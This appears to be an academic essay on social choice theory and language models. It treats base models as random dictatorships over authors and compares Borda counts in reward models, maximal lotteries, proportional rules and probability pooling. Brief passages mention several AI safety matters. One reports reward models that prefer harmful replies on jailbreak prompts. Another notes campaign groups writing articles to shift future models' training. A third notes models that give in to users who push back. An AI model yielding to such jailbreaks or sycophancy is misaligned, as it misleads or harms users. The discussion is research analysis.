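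*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) describes random dictatorships as arguably sensible, because everyone has a chance of getting their way and, over many decisions, everyone takes a turn. Its model allows people to hold different ethical judgements about what is good for society, which are closer to moral outlooks than the private tastes voters are usually assumed to have. A language model that answers thousands of people makes many separate draws, but taking turns would not make up for the loss in the hospital example. Authors with outlook A would average 0.485 over many draws, when they could have had 0.8 every time.

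Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2023), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, also consider random dictatorship very fair when every voter has the same chance of being picked, but they say its main fault is that it cannot compromise. They then calculate how far a scheme can depart from it and remain strategy-proof. Such a scheme can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability of at most 2/m, where m is the number of options. With four options the limit is one half, which is what k gets from Gibbard's pair draw, but a scheme that reaches this limit must in some cases give a probability of at least one third to an option that everyone ranks below the same alternative.

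Brandt and colleagues also prove that the random dictatorship result weakens only gradually as schemes become less efficient. If a strategy-proof scheme over four options never gives more than 5% probability to an option that everyone ranks below another, their formula implies that at least 80% of the scheme is still a random dictatorship. If the limit is 1%, the share is at least 96%.

Researchers have also tried relaxing strategy-proofness. Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, object that Gibbard counts a lie as successful if it benefits the voter on even one utility scale that fits their ranking. If a lie counts only when it benefits the voter on every such scale, some schemes that always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists meet this weaker standard.

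*Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) requires honest voting to be best only for voters with certain kinds of utility scale. One of its schemes chooses an option for certain when all but one of the voters rank it first, and otherwise draws a ballot at random. Honesty is best under this scheme for any voter whose first choice beats their second by at least as much as their second beats their last. The hospital authors do not meet this condition, since their first choice beats their second by 0.2 and their second beats their last by 0.8. Decisive schemes like this one make honesty best for voters who care mainly about their favourite, and those voters have the least to gain from compromise.

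### Authors who rank options equally

Gibbard's theorem assumes that ballots have no ties, but people who write about morality often think two policies are equally acceptable. Gibbard shows that the theorem fails when ties are allowed, using a serial dictatorship as a counterexample. One fixed voter, the dictator, always gets a first choice, and if several options tie for first, a "prime henchman" chooses among them. Nobody gains by lying, yet the scheme is not a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. Gibbard did not think this rescued the search for a good strategy-proof scheme, because such a scheme must still behave as his theorem requires whenever no ballot has ties.

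A fairer version draws the whole order of voters by lot and lets each in turn narrow the options that the earlier ones left. Brandl and colleagues give a case with four voters and four options, a to d:

- The first voter likes a and c equally, then b, then d.
- The second likes b and d equally, then a, then c.
- The third ranks a, d, b, c.
- The fourth ranks b, c, a, d.

The random order gives a and b a probability of 5/12 each and c and d 1/12 each. All four voters would be better off with an even chance of a or b, whatever utilities underlie their rankings. Brandl and colleagues prove that, with at least four voters and four options, no extension of random dictatorship to ballots with ties can treat voters alike, treat options alike, avoid this kind of waste and remain strategy-proof, even in a weak sense.

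If an author thinks x and y equally good, a base model reproduces whichever that author happens to write, perhaps each half the time. It does not use a second author's preference to break the tie, so it can answer y even if every other author in the training text prefers x.

### Authors who were not voting

Most people whose writing ends up in training text wrote it for some other purpose. Someone who defended waiting lists on a forum years ago was trying to persuade the forum, and had no reason to misstate a view to shift a future model's probabilities. A rule that removes the motive to lie has no benefit for such writers, and it still has the drawback that the compromise k is never chosen. People do shade their views in public, for instance to avoid offending readers, but drawing a ballot at random doesn't prevent that. Anyone who wanted to combine these writers' outlooks deliberately could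 give up strategy-proofness and use one of the many rules that Gibbard's theorem excludes.

Strategy-proofness matters more once people write to influence training. Suppose a campaign group with outlook C publishes articles on scarce medicine for models to learn from. If operators sample at temperature 1, the group does best by arguing for z, since an article for y would raise y's probability by the same amount as an article for z would raise z's. If operators use a lower temperature, the group may do better by backing y to make x less likely.

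Gibbard's guarantee also requires that each voter's chance of being picked not depend on their ballot. Training text may not meet this condition. People may write more about a subject as their views become more extreme, and a developer who filters out certain opinions gives people who hold them a reason to disguise them.

The bigger weakness is that authors gain ballots by writing more. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, shows that only one form of rule treats all options alike and ensures that nobody gains by casting extra votes or by staying away. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options and adopts one if every voter prefers it to the other, or flips a coin between them if voters disagree.

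Random dictatorship is not among these rules. The 100 authors disagree about all six pairs of policies, so any qualifying rule would give each policy 25%, almost regardless of what the authors wrote. Rules without chance do no better, since Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) find that they cannot protect against extra votes and abstention while also treating the options equally.

Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that these results assume extra votes are free, and then examine what happens when they are not. Each article takes effort to write by hand, but very little with a language model.

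### The same lottery without any lying

A result that doesn't involve lying would apply more directly to authors who never meant to vote. Peleg and Pattanaik (1986), in *Distribution of Power under Stochastic Social Choice Rules*, provide one. In their framework the list of available options can change, and a rule gives a lottery for every list and every profile. They impose three conditions:

- **Independence.** This is a version of Arrow's condition for lotteries. The probabilities depend only on how voters rank the options that are available.
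- **Ex post efficiency.** An option has no chance if everyone prefers another available one.
- **Regularity.** Adding an option to the list never raises the probability of an option already on it.

Peleg and Pattanaik show that weighted random dictatorship almost completely describes how power is distributed under any rule that meets all three.

Greedy decoding breaks regularity. If the hospital considers only x and y, authors with outlook C favour y, which wins by 55 to 45. Adding z moves their 20 votes from y to z, and x wins. Drawing a ballot never causes such a reversal. If z is unavailable, authors with outlook C name k, their second choice, and the probabilities are 45% for x, 35% for y and 20% for k. Adding z moves k's 20% to z and leaves x and y unchanged.

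This gives researchers another way to argue for the random dictatorship reading. Instead of assuming that a base model mixes authors, they could change the list of options and check whether the answers satisfy the conditions. However, changing the list also changes the prompt, which can affect the authors' weights as well as their choices.

A more basic limit on Peleg and Pattanaik's result is that it requires at least two more options than people, as Nandeibam (1994) explains in *Note On Randomized Social Choice And Random Dictatorships*. With 100 authors, that means 102 policies. Counting each outlook as one person still requires five, and the hospital has only four. Free-text answers could supply more, since k alone has as many versions as there are ways to weigh recovery, severity and waiting time. Nandeibam shows that with three or more options, strategy-proofness can replace both this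 requirement and independence, which brings back the assumption about voters who might lie.

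## Other rules applied to the same authors

The rules that Gibbard's theorem excludes give different results in the hospital case. From the same 100 ballots, plurality chooses x, instant runoff chooses y, and the Borda count and pairwise majority voting both choose k.

### Four counts of the 100 ballots

Plurality picks x on its 45 first choices, although 55 authors prefer y to x.

The instant runoff eliminates option k in the first round because no author ranks it first. It eliminates option z next, with 20 first choices. The authors with outlook C rank k second, but k is already out, so their ballots pass to y, which beats x by 55 to 45. The runoff uses more of each ballot than plurality does, but it counts an author's second choice only after eliminating the first, and by then k, the compromise everyone ranked second, has been eliminated.

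With four options, the Borda count gives three points for a first place, two for a second, one for a third and none for a last place:

- **x**: 45 × 3 + 35 × 1 + 20 × 0 = 170
- **y**: 45 × 1 + 35 × 3 + 20 × 1 = 170
- **z**: 45 × 0 + 35 × 0 + 20 × 3 = 60
- **k**: 45 × 2 + 35 × 2 + 20 × 2 = 200

This count uses every position on every ballot, and k wins. But it treats all steps down a ballot as equal, and it is easy to manipulate. If 31 of the 45 authors with outlook A falsely claim to rank the options x, z, k, y, then k falls 31 points to 169, y falls to 139, z rises to 122, and x wins with its original 170.

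Pairwise majority voting picks k, the Condorcet winner. But majority preferences can form a cycle that leaves no winner, as they do among the 23 voters in Conitzer and colleagues' example.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery extends pairwise voting to such cycles. It is defined by a game in which two players each name a policy, or choose one by lottery, without knowing the other's choice. The second player then pays the first an amount equal to the number of voters who prefer the first player's policy minus the number who prefer the second's, so the payment is negative if the second player's policy is more popular. In an equilibrium, neither player gains by switching strategies alone. The lottery that a player uses in an equilibrium is a maximal lottery, and no other lottery beats it on average.

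In the hospital example, a player who names k gains 10 against x (55 votes minus 45), 30 against y and 60 against z, and breaks even against k. No strategy guarantees a better result, so the maximal lottery gives k a probability of 100%. A player who used the ballot draw against k would lose, on average, 0.45 × 10 + 0.35 × 30 + 0.20 × 60 = 27.

Among the 23 voters, p beats q by 1 vote, q beats r by 3, and r beats p by 7. In a cycle of three, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so p gets 3/11, q 7/11 and r 1/11, or about 27%, 64% and 9%. A random dictatorship would give them 35%, 39% and 26%.

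The rule also has a flaw, because extra support can make an option less likely to be chosen. Suppose one of the two voters who ranked the options r, q, p moves p up to second place. The margin of p over q grows from 1 to 3, and the probability of p falls from 3/11 to 3/13.

Authors can also gain by lying under maximal lotteries. If all 45 authors with outlook A claim to rank x, z, k, y, they create a cycle, and the lottery becomes 30% for x, 60% for k and 10% for z. They gain from this if they value k at less than 0.75, on a scale where x is worth 1 and z is worth 0.

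| Rule | Information used | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | First choices | x 45%, y 35%, z 20% | No chance for a shared second choice |
| Plurality | First choices | x | Can choose an option that most voters rank below another |
| Instant runoff | First choices among the remaining options | y | Can eliminate a Condorcet winner |
| Borda count | Every position | k | Can pass over an option that a majority ranks first |
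| Maximal lottery | Margins of pairwise majorities | k | Extra support can lower an option's chance |

Every rule in the table except random dictatorship also gives up strategy-proofness.

### Reward models and the Borda count

Developers already use one of these rules, mostly without having chosen it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, raters repeatedly pick the better of two answers. The developer fits a reward model that gives each answer a numerical score, then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Developers usually assume that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)), where u is the score.

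That formula gives each answer a single score and does not include the rater's identity. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that when raters disagree, the fitted scores rank the answers by their Borda counts. An answer's Borda count here is the average share of raters who prefer it to another answer. For the hospital, 55%, 65% and 80% of raters prefer k in its three comparisons. These percentages add up to 200, which is k's Borda score from the ballots, and the sums for the other three policies also match their Borda scores.

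At the best fit, the total wins that the formula predicts for an answer, over all its opponents, equal the wins that raters gave it. Predicted wins rise with the score, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. The proof includes a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists, but this does not change the order. A language model that always wrote the highest-scoring answer would recommend k every time. If the 100 authors also served as raters, post-training could take the model from never recommending k to always recommending it.

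The theorem assumes unlimited data, scores that can take any value, and raters who compare every pair of answers equally often. The last condition can fail because raters usually compare answers that the model itself wrote, and a base model that follows the ballot draw never writes k. If raters compare only x, y and z, y leads with 135 points to 125 for x and 40 for z.

Developers also often penalise the model for moving away from the pretrained model during this training. With the usual penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its score, so an answer that starts at zero probability stays there. As Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out, the resulting model is somewhere between the pretrained model and one that always gives the answer with the most wins.

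Borda counting also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to score that information low, which helps most users slightly and seriously harms the students who need the money. If customers gave numerical ratings, the developer could fit the average rating, which is closer to a utilitarian sum and would reflect the larger stakes. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone. The Borda and average-utility orderings agree if raters' departures from the average are independent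 and follow the same distribution for every answer, under a mild further condition.

Their experiment used a public dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs of replies by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, so the judgments resemble the votes of an electorate with two outlooks. They fitted reward models and tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model fitted to the helpfulness half preferred the harmful reply to a safe one on 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model fitted to the harmlessness half and 25.1% for the model fitted to both halves.

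Siththaranjan and colleagues then fitted a model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. Ranking answers by the low end of that range cut the figure to 13.4% and lowered accuracy in judging helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%. These results are for reward models, which the experiment did not use to train a chatbot.

### Training towards a maximal lottery

Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider Borda the wrong rule for this job. In their example, two people rank their favourite colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red scores 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though three of the five put blue first. If green is not an option, blue beats red by three to two, although nobody has changed their preference between red and blue.

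They propose training models towards maximal lotteries, which choose blue in both cases. Their theoretical argument draws on a theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt. Arrow's impossibility result concerns rankings of options, whereas Brandl and Brandt let voters have preferences over lotteries and let the group rank lotteries too. Under some technical assumptions about those preferences, exactly one rule treats all voters alike and satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions. The lottery it ranks highest is the maximal lottery.

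A developer can approach a maximal lottery by training the model against itself. At each step the model writes several answers, and each answer's reward is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the others. An answer that most raters prefer to the current favourite gets a higher reward and becomes more frequent.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2b, a small open model from Google that had only been pretrained. They simulated 2,048 comparisons from the five-person population and trained one copy with a standard reward model and another by self-play. The reward-model copy answered red almost every time, and the self-play copy answered blue. With only red and blue available, the reward-model copy switched to blue. With a population whose preferences formed a cycle, the self-play copy gave each colour about a third of the time, whereas the reward-model copy settled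 on green, even though the population's preferences did not favour it over the other colours.

The experiment shows that training can reach the intended lottery in a case small enough to work out by hand. Every answer was a single colour word in response to one prompt. The self-play method also had some help, since it used the simulated raters' percentages directly and a tenth of each training batch was colours drawn with equal probability.

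With free text, there may be no answer that beats every other. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that there is always a Smith set, the smallest group of answers whose members each beat every answer outside the group. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, this might be a set of good summaries, any of which would do. They don't estimate how large such sets would be. A set containing both a defence of x and a defence of y would be little help to the hospital.

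### The case for proportional answers

Majority rules also have a problem that the hospital example hides, because everyone there accepts k. Suppose there are only two options and 51% of people prefer the first. Borda and maximal lotteries both choose it every time, but if two people in a hundred change sides, they always choose the other. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that such a policy misrepresents the population and reacts too sharply to small changes. They want the probabilities of choosing the two options to be close to 51% and 49%.

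Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, call this aim distributional pluralism and distinguish it from showing a range of views and from adopting a perspective on request. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many researchers have measured how far the distribution of models' answers departs from that of people's values, but few have tried to make the two match.

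Kim and colleagues state four conditions for a rule that returns a lottery:

- **Monotonicity.** An option that moves up in people's rankings never loses probability.
- **Pareto efficiency.** If everyone prefers one option to another, the lottery favours it.
- **Population-proportional alignment.** Every option's probability is at least some positive fraction, α, of the share of people who rank it first. When α is 1, the shares match exactly.
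- **Population-bounded manipulability.** If a group misreports its preferences, the probability of its favourite stays below a limit that depends on the group's size. The limit reaches 100% only if the group is the whole population.

Kim and colleagues prove that random dictatorship meets all four conditions, with α equal to 1 and a limit equal to the group's true share. Borda fails the last two, and maximal lotteries fail those two and monotonicity. But they also show that no method can learn a random dictatorship from pairwise comparisons. Suppose half of one population ranks the policies x, k, y and the other half ranks them y, k, x, while half of a second population ranks them k, x, y and the other half y, x, k. Every pairwise vote in both populations is a tie, so the comparisons are identical. But a random dictatorship would divide its probability between x and y in the first population,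 and between k and y in the second.

Pretraining avoids this obstacle because authors often state their first choice. A base model could therefore implement a random dictatorship that rating-based training could not reproduce, at least if raters only compare answers in pairs.

As a substitute, Kim and colleagues work out an upper limit on the share of people who could rank each option first, which is the option's worst result in any pairwise vote. They then set probabilities in proportion to these limits. For the hospital the limits are 45 for x, 35 for y, 20 for z and 55 for k, which add up to 155. The rule gives x 29%, y 23%, z 13% and k 35%, so every outlook's favourite gets about 65% of its proportional share. Option k does well because the pairwise votes are consistent with 55 people ranking it first. The rule handles lying better than Borda, since outlook C could not push z above 20%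 by misreporting.

No rule can both be proportional and always choose the Condorcet winner. Always choosing the Condorcet winner gives k 100%, while a proportional rule must leave some probability for x, y and z. Kim and colleagues add a setting, β, that shifts probability towards options with high limits. At β = 10, k's probability in the hospital example is about 72%.

They tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. A model trained on Borda scores chose films that people preferred to a random film 78% of the time, but it gave no probability to at least one film that someone ranked first. Under the proportional rule, the figure was 60%, and each film got at least 49% of its share. Results for text were less clear. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on answers in different styles, the smallest share rose from 38% under a standard method to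 50%. For answers pitched at different levels of expertise, it rose only from 13% to 14%. They used another language model to sort the answers into groups, and think its errors blurred the comparison.

One objection to proportional answers is that nobody reads all of them. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a user sees single responses in a conversation, each of which depends on what that user has already said. A model whose answers match the population overall could still give in to every user who pushes back. The hospital has a different problem, because it must adopt one policy and cannot divide its decision 45 to 35 to 20. Kim and colleagues also define a fair share by first choices alone, so the option everyone ranks second is not entitled to any probability.

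### Averaging probabilities or multiplying them

The rules so far start from rankings. Language models also assign probabilities, which can be combined directly. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, compare two ways of doing so. If Pᵢ(o) is the probability that author i gives to outcome o, and βᵢ is that author's weight, then

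- linear pooling takes the weighted average: P(o) = Σ βᵢ · Pᵢ(o);
- logarithmic or geometric pooling multiplies: P(o) = Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Linear pooling is the mixture formula, which Lee and colleagues describe as equivalent to a random dictatorship. Its difference from other rules is clearest when two equally weighted authors each put some probability on a compromise.

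| | x | k | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Second author | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Linear pool | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Geometric pool | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.18 |

In the geometric pool, x and y each score √(0.60 × 0.02), or about 0.11, and k scores √(0.38 × 0.38), or 0.38. The share of k is therefore 0.38 / (0.11 + 0.38 + 0.11), or about 63%. The shares of x and y are low because the second author almost rules out x and the first almost rules out y.

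The same shift occurs if each of the 100 authors spreads their probability over all four options. Suppose each gives 60% to their first choice, 30% to their second, 8% to their third and 2% to their last. Linear pooling gives x 30%, y 26%, z 14% and k 30%. Geometric pooling gives x 23%, y 25%, z 6% and k 46%.

Multiplication also lets any author veto an option by assigning it zero probability, however little weight that author has. In the original example, each author names only a first choice, so every policy gets zero probability from at least one author and the geometric pool is undefined.

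Averaging gives the best prediction of a text whose author was picked at random, which is the task a base model faces in training. Geometric pooling gives the distribution whose samples the authors would have been most likely to write, after an allowance for variety. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) makes a similar point about yes/no questions. Averaging is correct when exactly one of several cases applies and nobody knows which. Multiplying the odds is correct when two sources started from the same prior and have independent evidence about the same case. Geometric pooling is exact in some other situations, such as when both sources repeat the same evidence.

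The first description fits text prediction, since one author or another is writing the text. Whether it fits moral outlooks depends on what they are. If they are competing opinions about a question that has an answer, each might count as evidence, and averaging would be the wrong rule. But authors read and copy one another, so treating their outlooks as independent evidence would count the same argument many times.

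Lee and colleagues ask when every author benefits from pooling. They measure an author's welfare by the average log probability the author gives to the outcomes the pool produces. They prove that under linear pooling, no author can gain unless another loses. The same is true of geometric pooling with two outcomes, but with three or more, everyone gains in some cases.

Geometric pooling does not benefit the two authors in the table, though it lowers their scores less than linear pooling does. Each scores about −0.75 under their own distribution, −1.42 under the geometric pool and −1.74 under the linear pool. If their probabilities for x, k and y were instead (0.20, 0.79, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.79, 0.20), geometric pooling would raise both scores from about −0.55 to −0.53. But both authors already favour k in that example, and pooling only shifts probability to k from the less likely answers on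 which they differ. The measure also equates what people are likely to write with what they want.

There is little evidence on how the two pools perform with real models. *Information from coincidences* (2026) combined predictions that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, made from three paraphrases of the same prompt. Geometric pooling predicted the next token better on two of five tasks, averaging did better on two, and the fifth showed no clear difference. The tasks were factual and arithmetic questions, so the results have little bearing on moral disagreement.

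### Combining outlooks at each token

A group may want a new text that all its members can accept, not just a choice from a fixed list. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2026) represent each person by a language model prompted with that person's written opinion. The possible statements form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and a person's utility for a statement is the probability that their model gives it. In a toy example about energy policy, one person wants solar power and the other wants nuclear power. The statement "We should invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio" has probability 0.56 for the solar supporter and 0.63 for the nuclear supporter, while "go nuclear" has 0.20 and 0.60.

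Blair and Larson's first method produces a lottery over complete statements. The lottery maximises the product of everyone's expected utilities, known as Nash welfare, which also appears in theories of bargaining. It is in the ex-ante core, which means that no group of people could take its proportional share of the probability, put it on other statements, and make some members better off and none worse off. Blair and Larson prove that a program can then write the statement one token at a time and still follow the lottery exactly.

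In the hospital case, with utilities of 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 for first to last place, this method gives k a probability of 100%. The ballot draw is not in the core, because all 100 authors would prefer k to it. If second place were worth less than about 0.485, the best lottery would also give x some probability.

The second method searches for a single statement that leaves the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible. Checking every statement is impossible, so the program uses beam search, which keeps a few promising openings at each step and extends them. Blair and Larson compared it with other methods on three issues, scoring each statement by how unlikely it is for the person who likes it least, so lower is better. Beam search averaged 2.87, picking the best of four ordinary samples averaged 6.35, and the Habermas Machine, an earlier system that drafts whole statements and then holds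 a vote on them, averaged 15.69.

Those figures favour the new method for reasons besides fairness. Beam search directly optimised this score, and the same language model wrote the statements and supplied the scores. The Habermas Machine's statements came from a different model, which may explain part of its result.

A more basic uncertainty is how well a prompted model stands in for a person. Blair and Larson tested this with 42 people who had written their opinions on abortion and rated five statements. The more of a person's opinion the model saw, the better its probabilities matched that person's ratings, but even with the full text the correlation was somewhat low. They advise groups to treat the statements as material for further discussion, not as binding decisions, until researchers understand the methods better.

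## What a combined ethic would need

The rules compared so far turn many outlooks into a choice on one question. The hospital might also want to combine outlooks A, B and C into a single moral outlook that it could rely on for next year's questions. Someone with a moral outlook can normally carry out a plan, avoid contradictions, say which of two outcomes is better, and defend a verdict when challenged. A combined ethic should make all of this possible, and each ability suggests a test for a base model that samples from a mixture of authors.

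### Carrying out a plan

Suppose the hospital is considering a two-year treatment that it can begin only this year. Patients who stop after one year end up sicker than if they had never started. One outlook, with a weight of 60%, favours paying for both years of treatment. Another, with a weight of 40%, favours spending the money elsewhere in both years. Under both outlooks, the worst result is to start and then stop.

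Each year the hospital opens a new conversation and asks a base model whether the coming budget should include the treatment, so each year's answer comes from a fresh draw.

| Result | New draw each year | One draw for both years |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment runs for two years | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | 60% |
| Start, then stop | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% | 0% |
| Never start | 40% | 40% |

Each answer is efficient on its own, because one of the outlooks ranks it first on that year's question. The two answers together can still be inefficient, because both outlooks rank starting and then stopping treatment below either alternative. A single draw for both years is better for both outlooks, since it moves 24 percentage points of probability from starting and stopping to the full course of treatment.

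Part of the trouble is missing information. If the second prompt mentioned that patients were halfway through, authors with the second outlook would mostly argue for finishing, because they too consider stopping the worst option. But it is often hard to tell which earlier answers matter. Pettit, in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives the example of a political party that votes in March against raising taxes and in June for more defence spending. In September, a majority may favour more spending in other areas too, which conflicts with the earlier votes, even if every member's own views are consistent. Pettit argues that any group with a purpose builds up a record of this kind, which limits which later judgements fit with it.

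A base model is less likely to follow one outlook throughout a plan that requires more answers. With the two outlooks, the chance that five separate answers all follow the same one is 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 9%. With the hospital's original three outlooks, at 45%, 35% and 20%, it is about 2%.

An operator could remove the problem by drawing one outlook and describing it at the start of every later prompt. But then no other outlook would ever get a turn, and taking turns was one of the arguments for random dictatorship. The operator could instead make a new draw for each project, but then somebody has to decide where one project ends and the next begins. In Pettit's example, taxes, defence and all other spending are a single project.

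An ethic should also be able to change. A doctor may stop a treatment because new evidence shows that it harms patients, but a redraw changes the verdict without any new evidence.

### Three judges and a contract

One test of logical consistency uses a court of three judges, who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes this case from earlier work by legal scholars.

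| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge is consistent, but the court contradicts itself if it votes on each question separately. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit call it the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that decides connected questions.

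Suppose a base model has learned equally from these three judges. If someone asks all three questions in one conversation, the earlier answers rule out some of the judges. Saying the contract was valid rules out Judge 2, the next answer rules out Judge 1 or Judge 3, and the last answer follows from the first two. The three answers always match one judge's view, so they never contradict each other.

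If someone asks the three questions in separate conversations, the model draws a judge for each, giving 27 equally likely combinations. In eight of them, the answers are that the contract was valid and the defendant broke it, but that the defendant is not liable. In five others, the answers are that the defendant is liable, but that the contract was invalid, the defendant did not break it, or both. The answers contradict each other in these 13 cases, or 48%. In two more cases all three answers are no, which is consistent but matches no judge's view.

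List and Pettit prove that majority voting is not the only procedure with this problem. They consider procedures that turn the members' judgements on connected propositions into one set of judgements for the group, and they impose three conditions:

- The procedure works for every possible combination of consistent individual views.
- It treats all members alike.
- It treats all propositions alike, so if the same people accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither.

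No procedure meets all three conditions and always gives the group judgements that are complete, consistent and include whatever follows from them.

One way out is to let a single judge decide everything, which gives up equal treatment of the judges. Choosing that judge by lot restores some of it. Before the draw, all the judges have the same chance, and the probability that the court accepts any proposition equals the share of judges who accept it. The draw doesn't contradict List and Pettit's theorem, which is about procedures without chance. Still, random dictatorship has a real advantage in avoiding the inconsistency that voting question by question can produce. Its drawback is that the court ends up with one judge's view, and the other two contribute nothing to it.

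The court could instead vote on the two conditions and deduce the verdict. It would then find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. In a starker example from List and Pettit, three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety measure. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition still has a two-to-one majority, so voting on the conditions would commit the company to the sacrifice.

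That procedure also gives the workers a reason to lie, since any of them could block the sacrifice by voting against a condition they actually accept. A base model that drew a worker separately for each of the four questions would have a different problem, because in 8 runs out of 27 it would accept all three conditions and still reject the sacrifice.

A group avoids the dilemma if it has an odd number of members who can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. Majority voting is then always consistent, and the group's view is that of the person in the middle. Outlooks A, B and C cannot line up like this, because each ranks at least one pair of policies differently from both of the others. Even so, pairwise majority voting gives the consistent ranking k, y, x, z in the hospital example. None of the 100 authors holds that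 ranking, so it is a combined view, unlike the view of a randomly drawn author.

*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice. The 48% comes from an example that legal scholars chose because it causes trouble, so it doesn't show how often real outlooks clash.

### One ranking of outcomes

An ethic should also be able to compare outcomes, including risky ones. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a group could do this. The economists Federico Echenique and Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey restate it in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, with an imaginary planner who chooses for the group. It has three premises:

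- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The planner also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the planner does too.

It follows that the planner's utility for an outcome is a weighted sum of the people's utilities, with no negative weights.

Roughly, the argument starts with two lotteries that give each person the same expected utility. Everyone finds each at least as good as the other, so the planner must be indifferent between them. The planner's value for a lottery therefore depends only on people's expected utilities. Because that value and the expected utilities are all averages over the possible outcomes, the value must be a weighted sum of the expected utilities. The weights need not be negative, because the planner cannot rank a lottery lower for being better for one person and no worse for the rest.

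In the hospital example, with equal weights and the utilities used earlier (1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, from first choice to last), the totals are 80 for k, 48.5 for x, 41.5 for y and 20 for z, so the planner chooses k. But the theorem doesn't imply that the weights are equal. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten changes none of their choices, so we can't infer the right scale from those choices. If we multiply the utilities of the 35 authors with outlook B by ten, y beats k by 356.5 to 332.

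Harsanyi made a separate argument, in 1953, about someone who chooses a policy while imagining that a lottery will decide their place in society. A random dictatorship instead uses a lottery to decide who chooses the policy.

The mixture fails this test in the hospital example. A planner with a single ranking would choose among x, y and z by lot only if all three were equally good and no other option was better. But all 100 authors prefer k to that lottery, so any planner who meets Harsanyi's premises also prefers k, whatever weight each author gets.

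If second place were worth less than about 0.37 to everyone, a planner could be indifferent between x, y and z and not prefer k to them. The planner would have to give outlooks A, B and C weights of about 34%, 30% and 37%. Even this planner would have no reason to answer in the proportions 45, 35 and 20 rather than any others.

### Diamond's coin

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a lottery can be fairer than any sure outcome. In a hospital version of his example, two patients need the last dose of a medicine. Each has a utility of 1 if they get it and 0 if they don't. For a planner who weights them equally, the total is 1 whether the dose goes to the first patient, the second, or the winner of a coin toss, so the planner must be indifferent between the three options. Diamond thought the coin toss was fairer.

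If he is right, Harsanyi's second premise is wrong, because expected utility never ranks a lottery above the best of its possible outcomes. His argument is the best one for thinking that a lottery can be a moral position in its own right.

A defender of Harsanyi can reply that Diamond's description of the outcomes leaves out something relevant. Going without the medicine after a fair toss may be different from going without because a doctor preferred someone else. If the utilities include this difference, tossing the coin is better under Harsanyi's own premises. This reply protects the theorem from the objection, but the theorem then rules out less, because almost any preference fits expected utility if one can redescribe the outcomes freely.

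A planner who prefers a coin toss to any sure outcome also needs a reason to accept the result. If the coin favours the first patient, giving that patient the dose becomes a sure outcome, so the planner should want to toss again and keep tossing without end. To stop, the planner has to count the fact that the second patient has already had a fair chance. A base model has no memory of its draws in other conversations, so if someone asks again, it draws again, and the losing patient's family can keep asking until the answer changes.

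In Diamond's case, two patients have equal claims to something they cannot share, so no compromise is possible. In the hospital's choice of policy, the authors are not competing for the medicine, and they all rank the compromise, k, second.

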